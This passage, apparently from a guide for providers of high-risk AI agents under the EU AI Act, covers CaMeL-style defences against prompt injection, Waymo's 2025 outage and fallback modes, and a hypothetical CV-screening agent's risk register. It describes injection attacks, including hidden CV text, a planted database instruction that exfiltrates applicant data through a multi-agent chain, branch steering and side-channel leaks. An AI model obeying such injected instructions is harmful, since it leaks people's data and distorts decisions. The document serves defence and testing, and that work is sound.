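| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |

Adding the policies cut the number of completed tasks by almost half and prevented only a handful of attacks, but AgentDojo hardly tests the policies. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker wants a tool call that the program would never contain, so separating the two models is usually enough. An attacker who knew the design would change a value instead, such as Bob's address, and only a policy can stop that.

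The 77% and the 37.5% (18 of 48) come from different models and sets of tasks, so they do not contradict each other. A provider should still measure how many fewer of its own tasks get completed with its own policies switched on, because strict policies block some legitimate work, such as paying a bill to the account number printed on it.

Garby and colleagues partly address this problem in their own agent, Randori. Its planning model can mark particular values as acceptable, but only before the agent reads any outside data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 36 of the 48 banking runs with its checks on. Across three models, the attack succeeded in two of the 1,296 runs that included one, and both involved the altered payment document.

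Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on multi-step professional tasks. CaMeL without policies lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code for handling a tool's output before anyone has seen that output. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore had to add a description of each tool's output format, and a provider would have to do the same.

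All these tests used attacks prepared in advance, the method that made many filters look better than they were. Narisetty and colleagues noted in June 2026 that defences of this kind still lacked a systematic, independent test with adapted attacks. They tried one adapted attack on Progent, a related defence that checks tool calls against permission rules. The adapted attack succeeded in 2.6% of cases, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack, but they concede that it may simply have been weak.

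### What the design guarantees

CaMeL guarantees, as Peters-Gill and colleagues define it, that the agent's actions follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can influence which of the program's branches runs, but cannot add a new one. Engineers call this "control-flow integrity". If the provider has also written policies, the interpreter applies them to every tool call.

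Unlike a filter, CaMeL offers a guarantee that does not depend on how a hidden instruction is worded. But the guarantee holds only if the tags are right and the interpreter works correctly, and the policies protect only against what their author thought of.

The tags can be wrong from the start because CaMeL treats everything in the user's request as trusted. If a recruiter pastes an applicant's email into the request, the planning model treats the applicant's words as the recruiter's own. The provider could reduce this risk by adding a separate box for pasted text, which the interpreter would tag as untrusted.

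False content can also get through. Suppose the attacker changes the document's title in the notes but not Bob's address. If Bob is a trusted contact who may read both documents, the agent sends him the wrong one. CaMeL's developers also explicitly exclude attacks that only produce misleading text, so a hidden line in a CV can still lead to a flattering summary or a higher score for the applicant. CaMeL also does not correct mistakes the agent makes when there is no attack.

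Side channels can leak data indirectly. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two, and Garby and colleagues describe a subtle one in how the interpreter assigns tags. Suppose a program sets a flag to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an applicant has declared a disability. The interpreter tags the flag as confidential only if the program changes it. An unchanged flag stays untagged, even though it reveals that the applicant declared no disability. A later line that sends an email only when the flag is "no" passes the policy check, and the recipient learns the answer from whether the email arrives.

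Retries can also leak confidential data. When a policy blocks a program, CaMeL can try again, but the software that manages the retries does not track tags. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about the data, and fourteen such facts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN.

These leaks require programs with a particular structure, and an applicant does not write the recruitment agent's programs. Garby and colleagues found a simpler flaw that seems more pressing. When a program inserted an untrusted value into a longer text, the interpreter treated the value as trusted. Programs routinely insert values into text, so a provider should test its interpreter for this error.

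CaMeL remains vulnerable to users who approve every request. If the recruitment agent took 500 applicants' addresses from their CVs, every invitation would go to an untrusted address, and the recruiter might face 500 requests for approval. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands, so the recruiter would probably miss a dangerous request among the 500. The provider could instead take addresses from the application form and write a policy that lets each address receive only data about that applicant. The recruiter would then decide only the unusual cases. Somebody still has to write and maintain such policies. Willison is "deeply nervous" about leaving this to ordinary users, and for a high-risk system the provider should do it.

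### When one agent instructs another

Protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three agents, each running CaMeL without policies. One queried a database, one sent messages, and a coordinator instructed both. The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of all job applicants' information on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to also send the data to an outside email address.

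The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs. But the coordinator copied the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated that request as trusted, like a user's, so its planning model wrote a program that sent the data to Julie and to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted data becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to the next.

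Their solution, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter blocks any instruction that contains a tool's output, and the tags travel with the data. The researchers tested it on a version of AgentDojo that splits each task among several agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On the professional tasks, the additional protection lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average.

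A provider that splits its recruitment agent into a reader, a ranker and a mailer should therefore test the three agents together. Separate register entries for each agent would not cover this hazard.

### Simpler rules and rules for whole sequences

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) needs no special interpreter. It allows an agent to do at most two of three things within one session, which are to process untrusted input, to access sensitive systems or private data, and to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three requires supervision, such as human approval. A recruitment agent that reads CVs, opens all applicants' files and sends email does all three. Its provider could split the work between one session that scores a CV without access to email or other files and another that sends template invitations without reading any CVs. The rule is useful early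 in a design because a team can apply it to a list of tools. But it is much coarser than CaMeL, which can approve a harmless email automatically even when an agent does all three. The rule also arguably allows an agent to read a single CV and record a score without supervision, although a doctored CV could change that score. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design can follow it and still fail.

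*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes policies that take account of everything an agent has done so far. Reading a database and sending an email may each be harmless, but sending the email after reading the database may leak data. Before each action, a "policy engine" outside the agent gives each policy a score π, the probability that it will be violated. The engine combines the scores as v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, then allows the action, stops the task or asks for approval. Identical inputs always produce identical scores, so an auditor can reproduce each decision from the log, which would suit a risk management file. However, the formula assumes that the policies are independent. If two policies cover the same danger and each gets a score of 0.5, v is 0.75, even though there is only one danger. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

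If the agent opens an applicant's health record and then emails someone else an interview time, a policy over sequences of actions might stop the email because of what the agent has read. CaMeL would allow it because nothing in the email came from the record. CaMeL is more precise here, but it requires the provider to rebuild the agent around an interpreter, whereas a policy engine only has to intercept the agent's actions.

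Each CaMeL policy judges a single tool call, so it cannot easily express a rule such as "every applicant must eventually receive an answer". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole program before it runs. The software converts the program into a map of its possible paths and searches for any that break a rule. For the recruitment agent, it might find a path that sends a rejection before a recruiter has confirmed it. The planning model receives that path as a counterexample and tries to repair the program. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe program.

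### Tasks that depend on what the data say

The main practical objection to CaMeL is that it suits only tasks that can be planned before the agent reads the data, and the evidence largely supports this. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require new planning along the way. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require such planning and also require the agent to follow helpful instructions it finds, such as a web page's request to log in. On these tasks, CaMeL's performance dropped severely because it relies heavily on its initial plan.

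AgentDyn contains only tasks of the kind that CaMeL handles worst, so a provider should look at its own mix. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, sort tasks by how much the user leaves open, which for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| What the user leaves open | Example | Can CaMeL plan it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | "Invite applicant 4417 to an interview on Tuesday at ten." | Yes |
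| Details | "Invite applicant 4417 at a time that suits her, according to her email." | Yes, with a policy on the details |
| The action itself | "Do whatever the applicants ask for in their emails." | No |

Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeeded far more often when the user did not specify what action to take. The tasks that CaMeL cannot plan are therefore also the ones where other agents are easiest to hijack. An agent told to do whatever an email says has no basis for refusing an attacker's email. In such cases, most of the lost usefulness must be given up to keep the agent secure. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers from companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft, whose designs accept the same trade-off by deliberately preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

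A provider can often turn an open task into a plan with branches. Applicants' emails mostly ask for a few things, such as a new interview time, the withdrawal of an application or the deletion of data. The reading model could sort each email into one of these three categories or "other", and the program would have a branch for each. Emails marked "other" would go to a recruiter. An attacker could still choose which of the four branches runs by writing a suitable email, but could not add a new one.

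*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model has to prepare for screens it has never seen, so its programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five on AgentDojo. The agents retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models without CaMeL's restrictions. But an attacker could still do harm by influencing which branch of the program ran, which the paper calls "branch steering". For example, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice could make an agent click through to the attacker's website, because the program already had a branch for closing cookie notices.

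*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) proposes limiting the damage with COBRA, a system that gives each branch a list of permitted destinations and tools, which nothing on the screen can extend. COBRA also asks the user for missing security-critical values during planning. In the recruitment agent, the withdrawal branch could act only on the sender's own application and ask for confirmation before closing it. An attacker who steered an email into that branch could then withdraw only their own application.

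### Which high-risk uses can be planned

Many of the uses in Annex III follow a fixed procedure, partly because people in the same position should receive the same treatment. Such a procedure is easy to write as a program, although an attacker's text can still affect the result:

| Use | Can the provider fix the steps in advance? | What false or hidden text could still change |
|---|---|---|
| CV screening | Yes: read, extract qualifications, score, record | The applicant's score |
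| Exam scoring | Yes: read, compare with the marking scheme, record | The student's mark |
| Credit scoring | Yes: fetch records, extract income and debts, calculate | The income, unless the lender confirms it elsewhere |
| Benefit claims | Mostly, with branches for missing documents | The facts of the claim |
| Faults in an electricity grid | Only for faults that engineers have foreseen | The choice of response |
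| Criminal investigations | Rarely, since one document often determines what to look for next | The direction of the investigation |

If the steps are the same for every case, the provider may not need a planning model. Engineers can write the program once, test every branch and still run it under CaMeL's interpreter and policies. For CV screening, this would save the cost of planning each request and remove the risk that the planning model writes a bad program. The product would be less flexible than a general assistant, but a recruiter who only wants to screen CVs would hardly notice.

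Investigations and unforeseen faults need a different division of work. The agent could read and summarise documents without any power to act, while an investigator or engineer decides each step. A doctored document could still mislead that person, so the summary should link every important statement to its source.

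## Waymo's San Francisco outage and the design of fallback modes

When an agent faces a difficult decision, a common fallback mode is to wait for a person to make it, but this works only if somebody is free to do so. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led Waymo's driverless taxis to send so many requests for human help that some cars blocked junctions while they waited.

The AI Act, in the European Commission's text, deals with fallback in two places. Paragraph 4 of *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those in their environment. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which can include "backup or fail-safe plans". Paragraph 4(e) of *Article 14* requires that the people overseeing a system be able to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. Neither article defines a safe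 state, so the provider has to work out what it means for each use.

These rules do not govern taxis in California, and even in Europe, motor vehicles follow their own sectoral laws. But few companies have had to document a failed fallback in as much detail as Waymo.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. In uncertain cases, a car can request confirmation from a remote worker that it may proceed, and it waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmation requests as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

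The power cut affected nearly a third of the city. The timeline combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope well for several hours. |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the electrical substation that caused the outage and have to move a Waymo car out of the way. |
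| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual level, and answers slow down. |
| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car blocks it, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its taxi service. |
| 18:00 to 20:00 | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day. |

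Most reports came after Waymo had suspended the service, because ending new trips does not clear the streets of cars that are already there.

According to Waymo, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area that day. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help, though not all of these happened at dark traffic lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. That figure doesn't measure how long the stops lasted, so it would include a car that blocked a junction for half an hour before receiving its confirmation.

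The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. SFMTA concedes that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Waymo's records also have gaps, as the company knew of two cars that first responders had moved, while the city had documented at least four such incidents.

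The hotline had already failed once, in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response. Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. Slow answers in an emergency were therefore a known risk, in the language of Article 9, six months before the outage.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. This is only partly convincing. Waymo's managers reacted late, but the company also chose to design its cars to wait wherever they were, so they blocked junctions when answers were slow.

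### What changed afterwards

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised for the disruption, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the city's supervisors doubted the promised changes were enough.

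The city asked state regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of the fleet, and joint exercises to test them. The state's Public Utilities Commission requested more information, and in May Waymo submitted its procedures for rider safety during disruptions (CPUC, 2026). On 4 July, Waymo's cars again contributed to gridlock. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports that the mayor then asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Later that month, a congressman proposed federal standards (Pho, 2026, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*).

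In November 2026, the fallback became more gradual. California ordered Waymo off the freeways after problems in construction zones (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026), but the cars could still use other streets. The next day, Waymo, which had already reduced its fleet because of the forecast, paused its service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). It then agreed to pause service ahead of the next storm (St. Clair, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, 2026).

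Acting on a forecast is better than waiting for cars to get stuck. But an alert for dark traffic lights won't detect floods, so a provider also needs a trigger that works whatever the cause, such as the number of requests waiting for an answer.

### How one cause fills a queue

Suppose 20 reviewers can each handle 30 requests an hour, for a total of 600. Normal demand is 300 an hour, so they are idle half the time. If demand rises to 900, the backlog grows by 300 an hour. After two hours, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one will take an hour to reach a reviewer. Even if demand then returns to normal, the team needs two more hours to catch up.

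The provider could add ten reviewers, but it would have to pay them all year to cover a few bad days. The existing reviewers could spend 80 seconds on each request instead of two minutes, but people already approve too much when nobody is rushing them, as Anthropic's experiment with coding agents showed. Answering identical questions together is usually better. If 700 of the 900 requests are about whether a traffic light is out, one decision for the whole region leaves only 200 to review individually.

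The provider can also calculate when to switch modes. If an answer is useful only within five minutes, the team can have at most 50 requests waiting, and in this example the queue reaches that limit after ten minutes. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began. By then, with the invented numbers, a new request would have taken almost half an hour to reach a reviewer.

Average demand is a poor guide to this risk because the requests are not independent. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some taxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car separately.

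Language-model agents also have common causes of failure, such as a model update or a doctored CV template that many applicants share. Suppose the recruitment agent handles 800 applications a day and refers 40 of them to recruiters, who spend six minutes on each, or four hours in total. If a job website changes its CV layout and the agent's filter flags every application, the recruiters face 80 hours of work a day. The provider's support desk could be overwhelmed too, since every customer would call at once. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests had also delayed answers on its hotline, so emergency calls probably need their own staff.

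### A ladder of modes

A provider can avoid relying on a single fallback by defining several modes in advance. For the recruitment agent, they might look like this:

| Mode | What the agent does | Trigger | Who may restore the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full function | Reads and scores CVs, updates files and sends template emails | All checks pass. | – |
| Read-only | Reads and scores CVs, but changes and sends nothing | A tool returns unexplained errors. | The deployer's administrator, after a test run |
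| Human queue | Passes applications to recruiters unsorted | Somebody may have manipulated the scores, or the model is unavailable. | The provider's engineer and the head of recruitment together |
| Stop | Processes nothing, while a separate form keeps accepting applications | Data may have leaked, or recruiters cannot clear the queue in time. | Named managers at both companies, once they know the cause |

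The system does not have to go through the modes in order. A suspected leak should stop it at once. Read-only mode would be the wrong response to manipulated scores, because the agent would keep producing them.

Ordinary software should make the switch to a fallback mode, since a model that has gone wrong cannot reliably detect its own failure. AESIA's guide to robustness (2025) recommends that the system first alert the people responsible, then shut down automatically if nobody responds within a time the provider has established as safe. Returning to a higher mode should require a person, and the system should log every change of mode. Restoring service in stages is also sensible, for example starting with one vacancy. Waymo resumed service the next day, except in areas still without power.

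The human queue works only if there are enough people to handle it. AESIA's guide to human oversight usually recommends that a person validate every action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, but notes that this is often impossible at high volume. A provider should therefore tell deployers how many trained people they need when the agent is off. A deployer can check whether it has enough by switching the agent off on an ordinary working day and measuring how long applications wait.

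### When stopping does harm

Stopping the recruitment agent for two days does little damage if the employer extends the deadline. But Annex III also covers software that ranks emergency calls or patients by urgency, and if that software stops, a person with a heart attack may wait behind someone with a sprained ankle.

Such systems may also fail when people need them most. On the day of the outage, San Francisco's emergency line received 3,978 calls, compared with 2,785 on an average day. If the same power cut had disabled triage software, dispatchers would have had to handle the extra calls without it.

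In call triage, a safe state has to include another way to rank calls. Dispatchers could use a fixed list of questions that needs no language model, provided they practise it regularly. AESIA requires a way to deactivate a system immediately, but mentions a business continuity plan alongside it. For triage, that plan has to be ready before anyone deactivates the system.

Backup copies solve only part of the problem. In one of AESIA's examples, a system that helps police detect false reports runs in several data centres, so that a failure in one does not interrupt the service. But a fault in the model would be present in every copy, so the fallback should work differently from the main system.

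### Models that hand over when unsure

An agent can also hand over single decisions while the rest of the system runs normally. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive that a model should act only when its probability of being right is at least 1 − c_l/c_w, where c_l is the cost of a handover and c_w is the cost of a wrong action. If a wrong action costs ten times as much as a handover, the threshold is 90%.

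A long queue increases the burden of each handover. If that burden rises fivefold, the threshold falls to 50%. By this logic, Waymo's cars should have sent fewer requests as responses slowed, unless disorder on the streets had also made mistakes more harmful, which is plausible. For a high-risk system, the provider needs to set a minimum threshold, because residual risk must stay acceptable even when reviewers are busy. Once the queue is too long for the system to keep to that minimum, the system should change modes.

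Models do not reliably follow the rule on their own. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight of them on decisions that people had already made, including loan approvals, and told them how accurate a prediction was likely to be. GPT-5-mini handed over half its decisions when the stated accuracy was about 53%. Four other models handed over half of theirs at a stated accuracy above 90%. Neither size nor model family predicted this threshold.

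The models' estimates of their own accuracy were also unreliable, and were too high in 66% of the combinations tested. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%, but they were up to 38 percentage points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high when it judged whether online comments were toxic.

Telling GPT-5-mini the relative costs and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions about handing over from 64.7% to 87.1%. A small Qwen model reached 100% after special training, even on a type of task it had not trained on, but fell to about 84% when no accuracy was stated. It had learned to calculate from that figure, which a real agent seldom receives, so a provider would have to measure the agent's accuracy for each type of case and supply it. These models are no longer the newest, but results differed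 widely within model families, which is a good reason to repeat the test whenever the model changes.

An unsure agent can consult another model before asking a person. *ReDAct* (2026) passes a step to a larger model when the smaller one's uncertainty exceeds a threshold. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) uses two thresholds. The agent acts if the risk is low, checks its work once if the risk is in the middle range, and asks a stronger model if the risk is high. If neither model proposes a safe action, the agent asks the user or does nothing. Consulting another model first could considerably shorten the queue of cases waiting for a person, although both models may misread the same unusual document.

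The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that handing over control in time matters more when early errors are irreversible. The provider therefore needs to know which of the agent's actions are reversible.

### Undoing half-finished work

A stop can come in the middle of a task. If the recruitment agent stops after reserving an interview slot and marking an applicant as invited, but before sending the email, the slot stays blocked and the applicant never hears about the interview. Article 14(4)(d) requires that overseers be able to reverse a system's output, where appropriate and proportionate.

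Database engineers have had a method for such cases, the saga pattern, since 1987. Each step has a compensating action, and if a later step fails, the software carries out these actions in reverse order. Here it would remove the "invited" mark, then release the slot. *POLAR* (2026) describes two versions for agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it plans the task, while STRATUS keeps a list of completed actions for a separate undo agent. In a recruitment system the steps are mostly the same every time, so engineers can write and test the compensating actions themselves, which seems safer.

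Some actions have no adequate compensation. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?* (2026), illustrated here with examples for the recruitment agent.

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Read a CV | Act alone |
| Restorable | Edit an internal note after saving the old version | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | Book an interview room with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
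| Hard to recover | Change a recruiter's access rights | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Email an applicant | Never act without authorisation |

They classified 536 tools that agents can use. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57%, irreversible. These labels are drafts and depend heavily on judgement. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 ratings matched, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe.

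The rules also need reviewers. Waghmare and Sufi applied a version of them to 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, and it would have required human approval 1,904 times. At that rate, the 20 reviewers in the earlier example could support only about 380 runs an hour.

Undoing an action can destroy work. In the same study, an agent edited a file and somebody else then made a further change. Restoring the old file erased the later change in all eight tests, while merging the versions preserved it every time. When the two edits were on the same line, however, the merge method left the agent's edit in place for a person to resolve. If the recruitment system restored an applicant's file from the morning's copy, it could delete an interviewer's notes from the afternoon.

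The agent's memory has to match the restored data. If the software releases the interview slot but the agent's notes still list it as booked, the agent may invite the applicant to an interview that no longer exists. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment together, and keeps a record of the failed attempt. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on agents with lasting memory offered any way to roll back, and even fewer could undo effects outside the system, such as payments.

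The provider should design the agent to send the invitation email last, once the booking and the record are in place. The mail software can also hold each message for 30 minutes, so that cancelling it within that time undoes the action completely. After that, the employer can only compensate, for example by apologising for a mistaken rejection and reopening the application.

An agent is hardest to stop safely after it has sent an email but before it has recorded sending it. When the agent restarts, it should check the mail server before sending anything again. Engineers can test this by interrupting the agent after every step in a test environment and checking which bookings, records and emails remain.

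## The evidence file of a CV-screening agent

The AI Act requires several kinds of records because a provider may have to prove to an inspector, years later, that it restricted its agent's tools, tested the agent against attackers and planned its fallback modes. This section uses a hypothetical agent that reads CVs, ranks applicants and schedules interviews to show how a provider could connect these records.

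### What the provider has to keep

| Record | Rule | How long | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Article 11, Annex IV | Ten years (Article 18) | Small mid-caps may use a simplified form. |
| Automatic logs | Article 12 | At least six months (Article 19) | None |
| Post-market monitoring plan | Article 72 | Ten years, as part of the technical documentation | A voluntary template replaces a binding one. |
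| Serious incident reports | Article 73 | No period given | Some reports go to the EU's AI Office. |

Under Annex IV, the technical documentation must cover at least the system's intended purpose and design, its performance metrics, the human oversight measures, the risk management system in detail and later changes to the product. It must also include test logs and test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. AESIA's (2025) guide to technical documentation arranges this content in 12 chapters and explains where the results of its other guides belong. Under the amendment by the European Parliament and Council, a smaller company that chooses the simplified version of the documentation must use the Commission's form.

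The ten years run from the day the system goes on the market. If customers use the system for longer than that, the provider would be wise to keep the file until the last one stops. Each member state decides how the documents remain available if the provider goes bankrupt.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article doesn't list the events that a recruitment system should record. Nannini and colleagues point to a draft standard on logging, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, but until it is final the provider has to decide which events to log. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, since an applicant who complains in the seventh month may find that the log no longer exists.

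The post-market monitoring plan describes how the provider will collect and analyse data on the system's performance after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The old wording in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* required the Commission to adopt a binding template by February 2026. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III systems begin. A provider should probably draft its plan before the template appears and then compare the two.

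### When an incident needs a report

A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. For the CV agent, a breach of these rights rules matters most. If the agent showed one applicant's health record to another, the provider should assume that it has to report the incident.

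Deadlines for reporting incidents range from two to 15 days, according to the law firm Jones Walker (2025). The CV agent's provider would normally have to report as soon as it established a link between the system and the breach, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The employer may have much less time, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, generally gives it 72 hours to report a data breach. The provider's support contract should therefore use the shorter deadline.

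Article 73 also forbids the provider to alter the system during its investigation in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it informs the authorities first. The rule allows the provider to switch the agent off, but overwriting the faulty version with a corrected one may breach it. The provider should save a copy of the model settings, prompts and permissions before repairing anything.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports as an early warning system that also makes providers accountable. The Commission published the draft with a reporting template in September 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A provider can already check whether its logs would contain the information needed to complete the template.

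The duty's start date is less clear. The 2026 amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX. Digital Policy Alert therefore reads both articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in products under Section A of Annex I. But the postponed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so until they apply there is arguably no such system to monitor or report on. This second reading seems better, and it would give the CV agent's provider until 2 December 2027. Having a reporting procedure ready before then would take little work.

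Reports normally go to the national market surveillance authority. Under the amendment, they go to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, if the same company or group developed both the system and its general-purpose model. This rule has some exceptions, but recruitment is not one of them. OpenAI would therefore report to the AI Office about a recruitment agent it built on its own model, while a small firm using OpenAI's model would report to its national authority.

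Some deployers, including public bodies, must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. A public hospital would therefore need one to screen nurses' CVs with the agent, but an ordinary private employer would not. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January 2027 and that deployers will have to use the final version. The provider could help by supplying its register in a form the hospital can copy from.

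### One hazard in the register

The system, people, dates and results in this example are invented. A small software firm sells a CV-screening agent, version 3.1.4, built on another company's language model. Its customers receive 200,000 applications a year. A model scores each CV, ordinary software ranks the CVs by score, and a recruiter approves the shortlist. The agent then books the interviews.

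Hazard HAZ-07 is that the agent follows instructions hidden in a CV. This can lead to two harms, so the register has a separate estimate for each.

| Field | Higher rank | Exposed data |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | RISK-07a: an unqualified applicant gets an interview, perhaps at someone else's expense. | RISK-07b: somebody sees another applicant's personal data. |
| Highest acceptable rate | 1 in 10,000 applications | 1 in 1,000,000 applications |
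| Controls | CTRL-21: the software reads an image of the page, so invisible text does not reach the model. CTRL-23: the agent scores each CV in a separate prompt. CTRL-24: a recruiter reads every shortlisted CV. | CTRL-22: while scoring a CV, the agent can open only that applicant's file. |
| Tests | TEST-112, TEST-114 | TEST-112, TEST-113 |
| Fallback | MODE-3: the application goes to a recruiter without a score. | MODE-3 for a blocked request; MODE-4, a full stop, if data may have leaked |
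| Residual risk | About four undeserved interviews a year, and probably no more than 14 | No known route, but no reliable rate |
| Decision | DEC-15 | DEC-15 |
| Warning to deployers | WARN-4 | WARN-4 |
| Owner | Tomas Lind, head of engineering | Tomas Lind |

The entry gives rates instead of multiplying two scores, so a reader can check the estimate against the tests.

The permissions behind CTRL-22 are deny-by-default and differ between the agent's two jobs:

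| Job | Permitted tool calls | What the agent never receives |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Read the current CV; save a score for it | Other applicants' files, email, the calendar |
| Scheduling | Read the approved shortlist and free hours; book an interview; send a template to the address on the application form | The text of any CV |

A gateway, a program between the model and the tools, enforces the list. The database also enforces it, because the login for each scoring job gives access to only one file. Keeping these checks outside the agent also makes them easier to inspect. Kaptein and colleagues point out that nobody can audit or update a safeguard independently if it is part of the agent's own code.

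### A test of 300 attempts

For TEST-112, ten testers who had read the code of CTRL-21 each wrote 30 CVs for unqualified applicants. Every CV contained faint or disguised text meant to raise the applicant's score and make the agent open another file. The provider had set the limit for RISK-07a beforehand, assuming that 1% of the 200,000 applications, or 2,000, would be doctored and that recruiters would miss at most a quarter of the unqualified applicants on a shortlist. The provider accepts up to 20 undeserved interviews a year, so at most 4% of doctored CVs may reach the shortlist (2,000 × 4% × 25% = 20).

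Four of the 300 did (1.3%, with a 95% upper bound of 3.0%). In TEST-114, recruiters at customers that had agreed to a trial received shortlists that included 60 unqualified applicants. They removed 52 and missed eight (13%, with an upper bound of 23%). The measured rates imply about four undeserved interviews a year, and the upper bounds imply about 14. RISK-07a therefore passes, provided that real attackers are no better than the testers and that only 1% of CVs are doctored.

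The same test is much less informative about RISK-07b. No attempt exposed another applicant's data, which gives an upper bound of 0.99% on the leak rate. With 2,000 doctored CVs a year, that would allow almost 20 leaks, or about 100 times the acceptable rate. The provider would need about 30,000 attempts without a leak to show by this method alone that the risk is acceptable.

Only 11 of the 300 attempts tested the gateway, because in the other 289 the agent never asked for another applicant's file. The gateway refused all 11 requests, which gives an upper bound of 24% on its failure rate. If a report stated only "0 of 300", an inspector might credit the gateway with successes that were due to the model or the text filter.

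TEST-113 therefore left out the language model. Engineers sent 36 forbidden requests directly to the gateway and the database, covering every tool and every way of naming another file. Both rejected all of them. Coverage matters more here than the number of requests, because ordinary access rules always produce the same result for the same request. The test can still miss a route that nobody thought of, so the register gives no rate for RISK-07b.

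### The decision, the warning and a blocked call

Decision DEC-15 names the person who accepted the risk and the conditions:

> In DEC-15 (4 February 2028), Ines Moreau, head of product safety, accepts RISK-07a and RISK-07b for version 3.1.4. The decision expires after six months, or earlier if the model, the filter or any permission changes, or if the filter flags more than 0.5% of CVs in one month.

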